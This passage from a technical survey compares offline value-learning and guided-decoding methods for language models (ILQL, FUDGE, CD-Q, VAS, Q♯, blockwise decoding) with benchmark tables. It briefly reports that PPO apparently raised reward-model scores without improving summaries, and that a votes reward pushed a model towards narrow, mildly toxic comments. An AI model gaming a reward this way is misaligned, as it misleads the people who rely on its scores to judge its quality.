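A model that chose evenly among about seven comments would have an entropy of 2 nats. The results at moderate settings are more useful. At a strength of 4, both value-based methods produced comments that were less toxic and more varied than those from filtered fine-tuning. A user can choose a point on this trade-off after training.

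Filtering does worse here partly because toxicity labels are noisy. A borderline comment that happens to get a good label stays in the filtered data, and the model learns to imitate it. A value function averages over similar comments and learns that such comments are risky. To test this explanation, Snell and colleagues randomly relabelled the moderately toxic comments as either harmless or highly toxic. The filtered model's score fell from −0.74 to −1.61, while ILQL and the one-step method stayed at 0. The one-step method has no expectile, so the expectile was evidently not needed for robustness to this noise.

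When the reward was for positive votes, ILQL scored 9.83 out of 10 and the one-step method 6.23, according to a classifier that predicts votes. ILQL's entropy at that setting was only 0.18, so the gap isn't clear evidence for multi-step improvement. With both methods at a guidance strength of 1 and similar entropies, ILQL scored 6.29, about the same as the one-step method. Stronger guidance then raised ILQL's score and made the one-step method's much worse. ILQL's values were therefore better for strong guidance, but the resulting model wrote almost the same comment every time for a given thread. The toxicity filter also gave this model an average of exactly −5, with no measurable variation, so the votes reward seems to have led it to a narrow, mildly toxic kind of comment.

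All these experiments used GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with about 124 million parameters. No training run took more than three days on one GPU. ILQL took about twice as long to train as supervised fine-tuning, and it needs two networks rather than one to generate text.

### Whole utterances as actions

A token-level Q-function has to pass credit back through every word of a conversation. The alternative is to value whole utterances. *CHAI* (2022) applied conservative Q-learning this way to a chatbot that bargains over prices. A language model proposes several replies, and the chatbot uses the one with the highest Q-value.

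The conservative term is harder to compute for utterances. For tokens, the sum runs over a vocabulary that the network already scores. Nobody can list every possible utterance, so training needs sample replies from the language model. Snell and colleagues stored five alternatives for each logged utterance when they reproduced the method for Visual Dialogue, which took more than 30 hours of computing before training began. Under the yes/no penalty, the results were:

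| Method | Best score | Seconds per dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| ILQL, tokens | −5.57 | 5.1 |
| CHAI | −5.57 | 12.1 |
| ILQL, utterances | −5.89 | 22.1 |
| One-step, utterances | −7.35 | 20.4 |

CHAI was slower than ILQL and more sensitive to its settings, but it matched ILQL's best score when given 16 candidate replies. With four, it scored −7.03. A ranker can only choose among the replies it gets, whereas token-level guidance can build an unlikely reply one token at a time. Multi-step improvement added 1.46 points when ranking whole replies, compared with 0.34 at the token level.

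Recent work on agents has mostly kept the expectile but used actions larger than single tokens. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents* (2026) learns ILQL-style values for whole utterances, then trains the agent with advantage weights. *Best-of-Q* (2026) uses implicit Q-learning to rank the actions proposed by an agent that works from images and text. According to the paper, the method learns a near-optimal Q-function "without the extrapolation errors that affect other methods". The training targets do avoid extrapolation, but the Q-function must still extrapolate when the agent ranks a proposed action that is missing from the log.

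### Does it beat supervised fine-tuning?

*Q-SFT* (Hong, Dragan and Levine, 2024) cites two studies from 2023 for its claim that offline reinforcement learning "does not reliably outperform" supervised fine-tuning on dialogue tasks. The studies give reasons to doubt ILQL, but their results don't fully support the claim.

In *On the Effectiveness of Offline RL for Dialogue Response Generation*, Sodhi, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained small GPT-2 models to suggest replies to customers. A suggestion earned a reward of 1 if it was close enough in meaning to what the human agent wrote. For each conversation, the log contained the human reply and five replies from a fine-tuned model. They found ILQL better at ranking replies than at writing them, so they report only its rankings of the fine-tuned model's suggestions. On a retail dataset, 28.5% of ILQL's choices earned the reward, compared with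 26.6% for a filtered model and 25.1% for the original one. On a film-ticket dataset, ILQL nearly matched Decision Transformer (43.9% compared with 44.2%), and both beat the filtered and original models.

Sodhi and colleagues nevertheless call Decision Transformer a practical choice, because it performed comparably to filtered fine-tuning when trained on all the data and better when data was limited. They suggest that Q-learning offers little benefit for a single reply, because the possible replies form a tree, with no overlapping paths to stitch together.

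This argument is sound within its scope, and it also limits what the film example shows. Training only on the reviews that score 10 would teach a model to begin "The movie wasn't" without using any values. For a single response with a reliable reward, multi-step Q-learning therefore has an advantage over one-step values, but not an obvious one over filtering or conditioning. The case for it is stronger when rewards are noisy or a conversation has several turns.

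For the other study, *LMRL Gym*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2023) built eight multi-turn tasks with logs and simulators. Two of the tasks also have a version that hides the player's location. The researchers trained GPT-2 models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. In the scores below, 0 is the lowest possible return, 50 is the log's average and 100 is the maximum.

| Task | Plain fine-tuning | Filtered | One-step | ILQL |
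|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 58.2 | 68.9 | 75.0 | 99.9 |
| Maze, location hidden | 53.1 | 50.1 | 52.4 | 76.3 |
| Text navigation | 53.7 | 65.1 | 71.9 | 91.8 |
| Text navigation, location hidden | 49.7 | 60.5 | 71.6 | 83.7 |
| Wordle | 79.9 | 79.1 | 94.9 | 97.7 |
| Chess | 47.2 | 42.9 | 46.5 | 47.3 |
| Chess endgames | 35.1 | 17.7 | 50.2 | 45.8 |
| Twenty Questions | 57.1 | 77.1 | 87.1 | 82.9 |
| Guess My City | 30.0 | 48.0 | 88.0 | 75.0 |
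| Selling a car | 44.5 | 54.8 | 57.2 | 46.3 |

ILQL did at least as well as plain fine-tuning on every task, and did worse than filtering only at selling cars. A simpler value-based method beat it on all three dialogue tasks, which is a more serious problem. ILQL's large gains were in mazes and navigation, where different paths reach the same place and stitching can help most.

The one-step method that Snell and colleagues used bootstraps with $\tau=0.5$, so comparing it with ILQL isolates the effect of the expectile. Abdulhai and colleagues instead trained their one-step method's values directly on the returns that followed each token, without bootstrapping. ILQL's worse results in dialogue could therefore come from bootstrapping rather than from its more ambitious target policy. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, that bootstrapping may be harder to scale to complex text.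 A run with $\tau=0.5$ on the same tasks would have helped to separate the two explanations.

The best evidence for the claim by Hong and colleagues comes from their experiments. With a GPT-2 model of 345 million parameters, ILQL beat supervised fine-tuning at Wordle (−2.08 against −3.81) and Twenty Questions (−14.2 against −17.3), and was slightly behind at chess. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks with images and text, they used a larger vision-language model. There, ILQL was worse than fine-tuning on four of six task types, level on one and better on one, with an average success rate of 9.5% against 13.7%. These were comparison runs in a paper that proposes a rival method, so ILQL may have been tuned less than that method.

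Hong and colleagues offer two explanations for such failures. First, Q-learning regresses towards targets that move as the network learns, which becomes less stable in large networks. Second, the value heads start from random weights and don't use the probabilities learned in pretraining. The second explanation applies only partly to ILQL. Its reference model keeps those probabilities and contributes them during decoding, but its value estimates must still be learned from scratch.

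They tested how well pretraining carries over by training three sizes of GPT-2 on a tenth of the Twenty Questions data. Their own method, which stores values in a language model's existing probabilities, clearly outscored ILQL with the larger models. This supports their view that something in ILQL scales poorly. The result doesn't show which of the two explanations is right, because their method changes both the regression and the heads.

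A newer paper, *Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning* (Verma, Tec and colleagues, 2026), uses larger models to compare ILQL with values trained directly on returns. The tests used categories of objects, cars and products that were missing from the training data. The comparison included smaller and larger logs, and the smaller ones had about a tenth as many examples.

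| Task and model | Log | One-step | ILQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping, Qwen-3.5-9B | Smaller | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| Online shopping, Llama-3-8B | Smaller | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Online shopping, Llama-3-8B | Larger | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Selling a car, GPT-2 | Smaller | 26.7 | 27.2 |
| Selling a car, GPT-2 | Larger | 32.3 | 35.3 |
| Twenty Questions, GPT-2 | Smaller | 1.01 | 0.38 |
| Twenty Questions, GPT-2 | Larger | 2.22 | 2.60 |

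ILQL outperforms the one-step method in five of the seven rows, though some of the differences are within the margin of error. It does better at selling cars, where it did worse than the same kind of one-step method in the tests by Abdulhai and colleagues. In online shopping with Llama, ten times as much data hardly helped ILQL but greatly helped the one-step method. These reversals make it hard to recommend either method in advance, and without a supervised baseline, the comparison can't show whether either improves on supervised training.

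The choice of data made a larger difference than the choice between the two algorithms. Verma and colleagues also learned a weight for each logged conversation, using a small validation set from the same categories as the test. With the larger Twenty Questions log, this raised ILQL's score from 2.60 to 5.38 and the one-step method's from 2.22 to 3.83. Part of the gain presumably came from the validation set's examples of the test categories, which the unweighted runs didn't use for training.

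## Learning the value of the reference model's continuations

In Implicit Language Q-Learning, the policy being evaluated keeps improving during training, so the training targets keep changing. Holding the policy fixed is easier. Given a prompt and part of a response, a network can learn to predict the average reward the reference model would receive if it wrote the rest. This average is $V^{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(s)$, the value used in one-step improvement. Training does not involve a maximum, so it does not favor tokens whose values are overestimated. The predictions are also easy to check against the average reward from several reference-model completions of the same text.

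### Labelling every prefix with the final reward

Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, wanted text with a chosen property, such as a rhyme or a formal tone. If "success" means that the finished text has the property, Bayes' rule gives

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s,\text{success})\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,P(\text{success}\mid s,a).$$

The left side is the reference model restricted to successful texts. The model already supplies the first factor on the right, so only the second needs training. Yang and Klein cut each training text after every token and give each of these prefixes the label of the finished text, $r=1$ for success and $r=0$ for failure. For a classifier $V_\theta$, the usual loss is

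$$-\sum_t\big[r\ln V_\theta(s_t)+(1-r)\ln(1-V_\theta(s_t))\big].$$

The classifier predicts whether the finished text will have the property, not whether the prefix already has it. In one example, a line of verse had to rhyme with "fear" on its tenth syllable. After seven syllables, "clear" would have fitted the sentence but come too early. The guided model wrote "pretty" first, which moved "clear" to the tenth syllable.

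Mudgal and colleagues extend this to any numerical reward by using a squared error, and call the result CD-FUDGE. It works because, for texts that the reference model finished,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(V_\theta(s)-r)^2\mid s\big]=\big(V_\theta(s)-V^{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(s)\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}(r\mid s).$$

The variance does not depend on $\theta$, so fitting single rewards has the same minimum as fitting the true values.

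Estimates that average complete outcomes, like these, are called *Monte Carlo* estimates. They are unbiased but noisy. In the soup example, "Surprisingly" has a value of 2, but each text that begins with it is labelled 10 or 0, so the labels have a standard deviation of 4. Estimating the value with a standard error of 0.5 takes 64 such texts. Longer texts help less than they seem to, because 200 prefixes of one response all share the same reward.

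The problem is worse when successes are rare. For their verse experiment, Yang and Klein sampled 10 million texts from GPT-2 Medium, and essentially none contained a correct couplet. They therefore trained separate predictors for metre, rhyme and sentence endings, and multiplied the probabilities during decoding. The guided model completed 44% of 154 couplets correctly, compared with 21% for a fine-tuned model and none for the original model. Shakespeare's own lines passed the checker only 45% of the time, which suggests that it rejects many valid couplets.

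### Bootstrapping from the reference model's probabilities

Mudgal and colleagues also propose CD-Q, which uses the final reward only at the end of a text. Everywhere else, the target is the network's own average estimate for the next state:

$$\tfrac12\sum_t\big(V_\theta(s_t)-v_t\big)^2,\qquad v_t=\begin{cases}\sum_a\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s_t)\,V_\theta(s_t,a)&\text{if the text is unfinished}\\ r&\text{if it is finished.}\end{cases}$$

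Each update treats $v_t$ as a constant. The target for "Surprisingly" is wrong until the network assigns a value of 10 to "Surprisingly smoky" and 0 to "Surprisingly cold". After that, the target is exactly 2, with no sampling noise.

CD-FUDGE's predictions of response length were much noisier than CD-Q's in a test. Mudgal and colleagues suspect this is why CD-FUDGE did worse when they used it to choose between blocks of text. Some of the noise may come from unfamiliar text, since the test replies came from Reddit and CD-FUDGE had trained on the reference model's own responses.

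Given two complete replies, CD-Q picked the one humans preferred 63.1% of the time and CD-FUDGE 62.9%. The reward model that supplied their training labels scored 70.9%. A complete reply has no continuation to predict, so a perfect value network would have matched the reward model. Evidently, both networks did not learn to predict the reward itself accurately.

The exact average in CD-Q can also be a weakness. Han and colleagues trained a network with a separate output for each of 32,000 tokens and compared two bootstrapped targets, one averaging over the whole vocabulary and one using only the token that the reference model had sampled. The sampled version did much better. They argue that this is because rare tokens get almost no training, so their values are close to arbitrary, and the full average includes those values in every target. Their best results came from a network that takes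 the candidate token as part of its input text and outputs a single value.

### Between the two

VAS, the method that Han and colleagues built on that network, mixes the two kinds of target. They sample one batch of responses from the reference model, score them, and train with a squared error on the standard *TD(λ)* target. For a prefix with $n$ tokens still to come and a single reward at the end, this is

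$$\hat v_t=(1-\lambda)\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\lambda^{k-1}V_\theta(s_{t+k})+\lambda^{n-1}r.$$

At $\lambda=1$ the target is the final reward alone, as in CD-FUDGE, and at $\lambda=0$ it is the estimated value one token later. Han and colleagues used 0.95 for most tasks and 0.98 for teaching a model to use a tool. At $\lambda=0.95$, the actual reward makes up 38% of the target when 20 tokens remain in the response, and 0.6% when 100 remain. At $\lambda=0.98$, it makes up 14% when 100 remain. The early values in a long response therefore come almost entirely from bootstrapping.

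Setting $\lambda$ to 0 made their summaries slightly worse. The amount of data mattered more clearly. To measure errors, they had the reference model complete half-finished responses ten times each and averaged the rewards:

| Training responses | Mean squared error of values | Reward of the guided model |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 0.852 | 0.287 |
| 64,000 | 0.811 | 0.355 |
| 96,000 | 0.676 | 0.411 |

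Neither column had levelled off at 96,000. Han and colleagues sampled the batch at a *temperature* of 0.7, which favours more likely tokens, so the values apply to a slightly more predictable version of the reference model.

### When someone else wrote the text

Suppose a shop's human operators can see a parcel-tracking screen. Replies that begin "Your parcel is now in" nearly always earn a thumbs-up, because the operator goes on to name the right town. A network trained on these logs by Monte Carlo regression will give that opening a high value. The reference model has no tracking screen and would name a town at random, so the opening has a low value under the reference model. The regression is accurate, but it estimates the operators' value function, $V^\mu$, instead of the reference model's, $V^{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$. TD(λ) on the logs has the same problem, because the operators also chose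 the later states it uses.

CD-Q corrects for who wrote the texts by weighting the possible next tokens in its target by the reference model's probabilities. The texts can therefore come from anyone, provided that someone has scored them. Training has to query the reference model at every logged prefix, but the model doesn't have to generate any text. The target also requires a value for each wrong town. If the operators never named a wrong town, nothing in the log shows that doing so is bad, and the network has to extrapolate those values from other examples.

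Importance weights are another possible correction, but they have the huge variance described earlier. The most direct correction is to have the reference model complete the logged prefixes, then score the completions. This estimates the value of the reference model's own continuations, but it requires generating new data instead of learning from the log alone.

The mismatch is not always harmful. Suppose skilled writers follow "Surprisingly" with "smoky" 80% of the time. Their value for the opening is 8, while the reference model's is 2. A model steered with $\eta=3$ would choose "smoky" 88% of the time, so 8 predicts its reward better than 2 does. Chakraborty and colleagues rely on this when they estimate values from the continuations of an already aligned model. The parcel example differs because steering can't give the model the information the operators had.

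A property that is visible early in a text also depends less on who writes the rest. Yang and Klein trained a formality predictor on human-written sentences and used it to guide a Spanish–English translation model. Average formality rose from 0.41 to 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the translations stayed about as accurate.

### Learning the whole distribution of rewards

An average is enough for one-step improvement, but the KL-regularised optimum needs $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^{r/\eta}]$. A network could learn that quantity directly, but only for one $\eta$. In Q♯, Zhou and colleagues instead train a network to predict how likely each possible reward is when the reference model finishes the text. They divide the rewards into bins and use the cross-entropy loss

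$$-\ln\hat z_\theta\big(\text{bin}(r)\mid s,a\big),$$

where $\hat z_\theta$ is the predicted probability of the bin that the reward fell into. During decoding, each token's weight is $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\sum_i\hat z_i\,e^{r_i/\eta}$, where $r_i$ is the reward for bin $i$.

For the soup, the network would learn that "Surprisingly" leads to a score of 10 with probability 0.2 and otherwise 0, and that "Pleasantly" leads to 6 with probability 0.75 and otherwise 2. Those four numbers give the soft values at any setting:

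| η | Soft value of "Pleasantly" | Soft value of "Surprisingly" | Probability of "Surprisingly" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.1 | 3.0 | 45% |
| 3 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 52% |
| 1 | 5.7 | 8.4 | 94% |

If the reward is only ever 0 or 1, the distribution reduces to one number, the probability $p$ of success. The token's weight is then proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,\big(p+(1-p)\,e^{-1/\eta}\big).$$

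At $\eta=0.1$, the exponential $e^{-1/\eta}$ is about 0.00005, so the rule is practically FUDGE's, $\pi_{\text{ref}}\cdot p$. Zhou and colleagues distinguish their method from FUDGE by saying that FUDGE does not solve the KL-regularised problem. For binary rewards, however, FUDGE's rule is the limit of the solution as $\eta$ approaches 0. Their experiments use only binary rewards, so they do not test the more general histogram.

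Liu, Chen and colleagues have since applied distributional values to training a model's weights in *Beyond Scalar Critics*. They argue that predicting a single average hides the tails of the reward distribution. That can matter for graded rewards, but $p$ fully determines the distribution of a strictly binary reward.

| Procedure | Training texts | Target for a prefix | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| FUDGE | Samples from the reference model, or labelled text from elsewhere | Final label | Cross-entropy |
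| CD-Q | Any scored texts | Average next value under the reference model | Squared error |
| VAS | One batch from the reference model | Mixture of later values and the final reward | Squared error |
| Q♯ | Several rounds of texts that the reference model finishes | Final reward, as a category | Cross-entropy |

### New data in rounds

Q♯ is not an offline method. After training on the reference model's responses, it collects more data as follows:

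1. The guided model writes the start of a response, up to a randomly chosen point.
2. The unguided reference model writes the rest.
3. A program scores the result, and every prefix after the switch becomes a training example.
4. The new examples join the old ones, and the value network trains again on all of them.

The prefixes change, but the quantity to learn stays the same because the reference model always finishes the text. Zhou and colleagues think the prefixes need to change because guidance leads the model to write ones that the reference model rarely produces, and a network trained only on the reference model's text may be inaccurate there. The imitation-learning result follows the same reasoning, since corrections on the learner's own states stopped errors from compounding.

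The second round raised accuracy slightly on problems held out from the training sets, from 82.3% to 83.5% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and from 67.4% to 68.5% on MATH, a set of competition problems. Further rounds made no major difference. Training on every prefix after the switch, instead of only the first, raised accuracy more, by 1.8 points on GSM8K and 2.9 on MATH. Using cross-entropy instead of squared error raised it by 0.9 points on GSM8K and 2.0 on MATH.

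The papers disagree about whether VAS is offline. Zhou and colleagues describe controlled decoding and VAS as offline because both methods train on a fixed dataset. Han and colleagues contrast VAS with the offline setting of Implicit Language Q-Learning and say that VAS assumes "online interactions with the environment", meaning access to prompts and a reward function. Both descriptions are accurate. The VAS dataset is fixed once training starts, but the reference model must first write it and a reward function must score it, so VAS does not learn from an existing log. Of the four procedures, only CD-Q is designed to estimate the reference model's values from other people's text.

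Zhou and colleagues prove that a version of Q♯ approaches the KL-regularised optimum. The proof assumes that the next state is certain, as it is within a single response, and that some setting of the value network represents the true reward distribution. For binary rewards, the total shortfall over $K$ rounds is at most a constant times

$$|\mathcal A|\left(\sqrt{\beta\sum_{k,t}\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1-p}{p}\Big]}+\beta\max\frac1p\right),$$

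where $|\mathcal A|$ is the size of the vocabulary and $\beta$ depends on how hard the distribution is to learn and how much confidence we want. If $\beta$ grows slowly and $p$ stays away from zero, the average shortfall falls roughly as $1/\sqrt K$.

The bound is far too loose to predict performance. Llama 3's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens. If the reference model never succeeds from some point, $1/p$ is infinite. The general version of the theorem then replaces it with $e^{1/\eta}$, which is about 22,000 at $\eta=0.1$. The theorem also requires collecting new data, so it gives no guarantee for a fixed log.

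### Repairing a shortcut

In the star-graph task, several paths lead out from a central node. The model reads the list of connections and must write the path from the centre to a given goal. Only the first step is difficult, because after that each node has one way forward. Models trained on next-token prediction learn to pick a first node at random and follow its path to the end, so with $d$ paths they are right $1/d$ of the time.

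Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on 200,000 such graphs until they had this flaw, then tried to repair it with another 200,000. They gave the value networks one correct path and one incorrect path per graph, labelled 1 and 0. Q♯ reached nearly perfect accuracy on new graphs, and controlled decoding did about as well. The accuracy of REINFORCE and of RPO, a variant of the preference method DPO, stayed at $1/d$ or lower. DPO itself made both the correct and the incorrect paths less likely, and its accuracy fell to zero on the larger graphs.

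A transformer may have trouble unlearning the shortcut once it has learned it. A separate network avoids this problem because it only has to recognise a good first node, and the old model can produce the rest.

The result favours a separate guide over new weights, but it does not show which value function is better. After the first node, the reference model almost always follows the path correctly, so the reward hardly varies and the one-step and soft values agree. For the same reason, it doesn't matter that the correct paths came from the puzzle's solution rather than the model. The experiment used a fixed set of labelled paths, so it is better evidence for offline learning than the maths experiments are.

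### Mathematics problems

For the maths experiments, Zhou and colleagues used two 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama as reference models and a 1-billion-parameter Llama as the value network. The reference model wrote 16 solutions to each training problem, and they discarded problems where all 16 were right or all were wrong. They then collected a second round of data for Q♯. Their CD baseline represents both controlled decoding and VAS because the two methods share a guidance formula, but it does not reproduce their separate training procedures.

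| Reference model and test | Accuracy alone | With CD | With Q♯ | KL, CD | KL, Q♯ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, GSM8K | 69.1% | 77.8% | 78.4% | 6.4 | 2.7 |
| Llama 3.1, GSM8K | 82.9% | 84.5% | 85.1% | 7.4 | 3.7 |
| Llama 3, MATH | 25.4% | 24.9% | 27.1% | 15.3 | 7.1 |
| Llama 3.1, MATH | 43.9% | 45.3% | 46.7% | 26.8 | 8.7 |

The accuracy gaps between CD and Q♯ are small. The MATH test had 500 problems with one attempt each, so each score has a standard error of about two points. If CD trained on a single batch, as VAS does, Q♯'s second round alone could explain the 0.6-point gap on GSM8K. The difference in KL divergence is much larger and appears in every row. On held-out GSM8K problems, Q♯ was also more accurate than CD at the same divergence.

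The two formulas show why. Suppose the network estimates that one token leads to a correct answer 70% of the time and another 60%. Q♯ favours the first by a factor of about 1.2, however small $\eta$ gets. CD favours it by $e^{0.1/\eta}$, which is 2.7 at $\eta=0.1$ and 148 at $\eta=0.02$. If the ten-point difference is an estimation error, CD amplifies it much more. This is consistent with the results of Zhou and colleagues. When they strengthened the guidance, CD's divergence rose sharply and its accuracy fell below the reference model's, while Q♯ remained stable. Besides having the better target, soft values may therefore do better here partly because they amplify errors less.

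Estimation error probably limits performance more than the choice between the two methods does. With exact soft values at $\eta=0.1$, the guided model would solve a problem 99.5% of the time if the reference model solves it once in 100 attempts. The actual gains were between 2 and 9 points.

The same kind of small network could also guide much larger models. On MATH, a 1-billion-parameter guide raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B from 60.6% to 63.1%, and a 3-billion-parameter guide raised it to 64.1%. With the same guides, the accuracy of the older Llama 3 70B rose from 45.6% to 46.4% and 46.7% respectively, but these gains are within the noise.

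Zhou and colleagues also used the value network to score finished solutions. Choosing the highest-scoring of eight unguided solutions raised Llama 3's accuracy on GSM8K from 69.1% to 85.9%, far more than guiding a single solution did. But taking the most common of the eight answers, without the value network, gave 85.8%. On MATH, Llama 3.1's most common answer was right 57.0% of the time, and the answer the network scored highest was right 54.0% of the time. Using the network to weight the votes worked better than either method, with accuracy of 88.5% on GSM8K and 59.2% on MATH.

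## Using a value function while decoding

Zhou and colleagues used the same value network to guide single solutions token by token and to choose among eight finished ones. Choosing among finished solutions raised accuracy much more, but the model had to write eight solutions each time. Other decoding rules fall between these two, using values to choose what to keep after each block of tokens or step of reasoning.

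### Reweighting single tokens

The tokenwise rule of Mudgal and colleagues multiplies each token's reference probability by $e^{V/\eta}$, where $V$ is the estimated value of the text with that token appended. The decoder then rescales the products to sum to 1 and samples the next token from the resulting distribution.

Suppose a customer asks the invented shop about returning a lamp, and the reply can begin with any of four tokens. The reward is 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 otherwise, so each value is the chance of a thumbs-up.

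| First token | Reference probability | Value | All scored, 1/η = 2 | All scored, 1/η = 10 | Top two scored, 1/η = 10 | Best of four draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 50% | 0.6 | 61% | 33% | 94% | 77% |
| Sorry | 30% | 0.2 | 16% | 0.4% | 1% | 1% |
| No | 15% | 0.4 | 12% | 1% | 4% | 3% |
| Certainly | 5% | 0.9 | 11% | 66% | 1% | 19% |

At a guidance strength $1/\eta$ of 2, the rule multiplies the weight of "Certainly" by 6.0 and that of "Yes" by 3.3, so "Yes" is still the most likely opening. At a strength of 10, the factors are about 8,100 and 400, and "Certainly" becomes the most likely. The expected value rises from 0.47 under the reference model to 0.54 at a strength of 2 and 0.79 at a strength of 10. The larger gain depends on the estimated value of 0.9 for "Certainly" being right, and the value network was probably trained on few replies that begin with that word.

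Let $m$ be the compute needed to run the language model on one token and $n$ the compute needed to run the value network on one. In VAS, the value network takes each candidate token as part of its input, so scoring all 32,000 tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary would require $m+32{,}000\,n$ for every token generated. Han and colleagues therefore score only the $k$ most probable tokens and give all the others the average of those $k$ values, which reduces the compute to $m+kn$. With $k=2$ in the example, "No" and "Certainly" both get a value of 0.4, and the probability of "Certainly" falls almost to zero because the network never scores it.

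Without the average, the unscored tokens would in effect have a value of 0, and subtracting 1 from every reward would change the probabilities when it shouldn't. "Yes" and "Sorry" would then have values of −0.4 and −0.8, and at a strength of 10 the two unscored tokens would get 96% of the probability. When Han and colleagues removed the average in a test on summaries, the results got considerably worse.

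A network with a separate output for every token in the vocabulary can score all the candidates in one pass, for a total computation of $m+n$. Mudgal and colleagues do this, and *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) proposes a reward model with the same design, so the computation it needs doesn't depend on $k$. However, Han and colleagues found that such a network had poorly trained values for rare tokens. Ignoring all but the most likely tokens helped a lot. The exact cut-off hardly mattered up to about 2,000 tokens, but the results got worse beyond that. They also tried splitting each output into a value for the text so far and an advantage for the token, with the advantages starting at zero. A token that gets no training then has the value of the text so far instead of an arbitrary number. This helped too, though not enough to match VAS.

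### Keeping the best of several drafts

In *best-of-N* sampling, the reference model writes $N$ complete responses, a reward model scores them, and the software keeps the one with the highest score. It doesn't need a value for unfinished text. The last column of the table shows the same idea applied to a single token with four draws. Only the ranking of the values matters, so "Certainly" would still come first 19% of the time if its value were 9 instead of 0.9. Nor can any option become more than $N$ times as probable as it was under the reference model. The KL divergence from the reference model is at most

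$$\ln N-\frac{N-1}{N},$$

which is 0.64 for four drafts and 2.93 for 50.

That limit also makes best-of-N expensive. If the reference model writes a suitable response once in a thousand attempts, finding one takes about a thousand drafts. Blockwise controlled decoding applies the selection several times within a response. The model writes $K$ alternative blocks of $M$ tokens, the value network scores the text up to the end of each, and the software keeps the best block and continues from there. For a response of $L$ tokens, Mudgal and colleagues bound the divergence by adding up the blocks:

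$$\left\lceil \frac{L}{M}\right\rceil\left(\ln K-\frac{K-1}{K}\right).$$

Six drafts of each of three blocks give a bound of 2.88, close to that of best-of-50, although the model generates only six tokens for each one it keeps. A reader can also see the first block as soon as the software chooses it, rather than waiting for complete responses as with best-of-N.

Step-level beam search keeps several partial texts at once, so one misjudged step doesn't necessarily ruin the result. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for LLM Multi-Step Reasoning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2024) uses it for mathematics. At each step, the model writes $B$ possible next steps for each of $B$ partial solutions, and the search keeps the $B$ highest-valued of the resulting $B^2$ candidates.

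Here is the approximate compute per token of the final text. The last column assumes the language model and scoring network are the same size.

| Rule | Cost | Multiple of ordinary sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | m | 1 |
| Reweighting every token, all scored in one pass | m + n | 2 |
| Scoring the top 20 tokens separately | m + 20n | 21 |
| Best of 6 blocks | 6(m + n) | 12 |
| Beam search with B = 7 | 49(m + n) | 98 |
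| Best of 50 responses | 50(m + n) | 100 |

These figures measure computation, not waiting time. Hardware can generate many drafts in parallel, but tokenwise guidance has to finish scoring one token before the model can start on the next.

### Controlled decoding against best-of-K

Mudgal and colleagues tested their rules on PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google model from 2023, with a value network of the same size. Their first reward was the logarithm of a reply's length. This isn't a useful goal, but it has no noise and doesn't stand in for a hidden quality that the model could sacrifice. Blockwise decoding with the bootstrapped value network, CD-Q, produced very similar length and divergence at $K=6$ to best-of-K at $K=50$. Tokenwise guidance did worse than blockwise decoding, but it still gave longer replies at a given divergence than PPO, DPO or IPO, a variant of DPO.

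Helpfulness and harmlessness were harder to improve. With a larger PaLM 2 model as the judge, tokenwise guidance offered little improvement over the fine-tuned baselines. Blockwise guidance did substantially better but didn't match best-of-K. On summaries of Reddit posts, blockwise guidance beat IPO but again fell short of best-of-K.

The accuracy of the scores probably explains much of the difference between the tasks. Best-of-K uses the reward model, which was about 71% accurate on complete replies, compared with about 63% for the value networks. The value networks were only 62–63% accurate even on the training pairs, where the reward model reached 80%, so overfitting can't explain the gap. Mudgal and colleagues suspect noise in the training data. A reply's length is much easier to learn, so the value network loses less accuracy on that task.

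Their test of block size fits this explanation. Shorter blocks, which require more decisions based on predictions about unfinished text, generally gave a worse trade-off between quality and divergence. They kept blocks no longer than 32 tokens because the savings over best-of-K vanish with longer ones.

The comparison may make the trade-offs of best-of-K and blockwise decoding look worse than they are, because their divergence figures are the upper bounds given above, whereas those for PPO and DPO were measured directly.

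Fine-tuning and guidance also work together. With blockwise guidance, a DPO model at $K=8$ reached a trade-off similar to that of the original model at $K=32$. With the same number of drafts, blockwise guidance of the original model produced a better length trade-off than best-of-K from the DPO model. On helpfulness and harmlessness, blockwise guidance and best-of-K performed about equally when both were applied to the DPO model with four drafts.

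A value network can also guide a model that it wasn't trained for. Mudgal and colleagues replaced the language model with a larger PaLM 2 model in both the length and the helpfulness tests without retraining the value network, and the results were comparable to best-of-K. The values were not strictly correct for the larger model, because they predicted how the smaller one would finish the text, but a reply that starts rudely probably ends badly whichever PaLM 2 model writes it. All the models came from one family, which should make transfer easier. Transfer is also simpler with blockwise guidance, because the value network only needs to read finished blocks, while tokenwise guidance has to match its values to the other model's vocabulary.

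### VAS against PPO, FUDGE and best-of-128

Han and colleagues guided LLaMA models with 7 billion parameters, using a value network of the same size. They first tested summaries on three qualities: support in the source, coverage of the main ideas, and conciseness. GPT-4 compared pairs of summaries, and these are its average preferences across the three:

| VAS compared with | GPT-4 preferred VAS |
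|---|---|
| Reference model | 75.0% |
| PPO | 60.1% |
| FUDGE | 59.7% |
| PPO with tree search | 57.0% |
| Best-of-128 | 49.1% |

PPO earned a higher reward than VAS on conciseness, but GPT-4 preferred the VAS summaries 56% of the time. PPO had apparently learned to raise the reward model's scores in ways that didn't make the summaries better. FUDGE's classifier was trained on the human labels, not the reward model's scores, so the comparison with FUDGE reflects differences in training signal as well as method.

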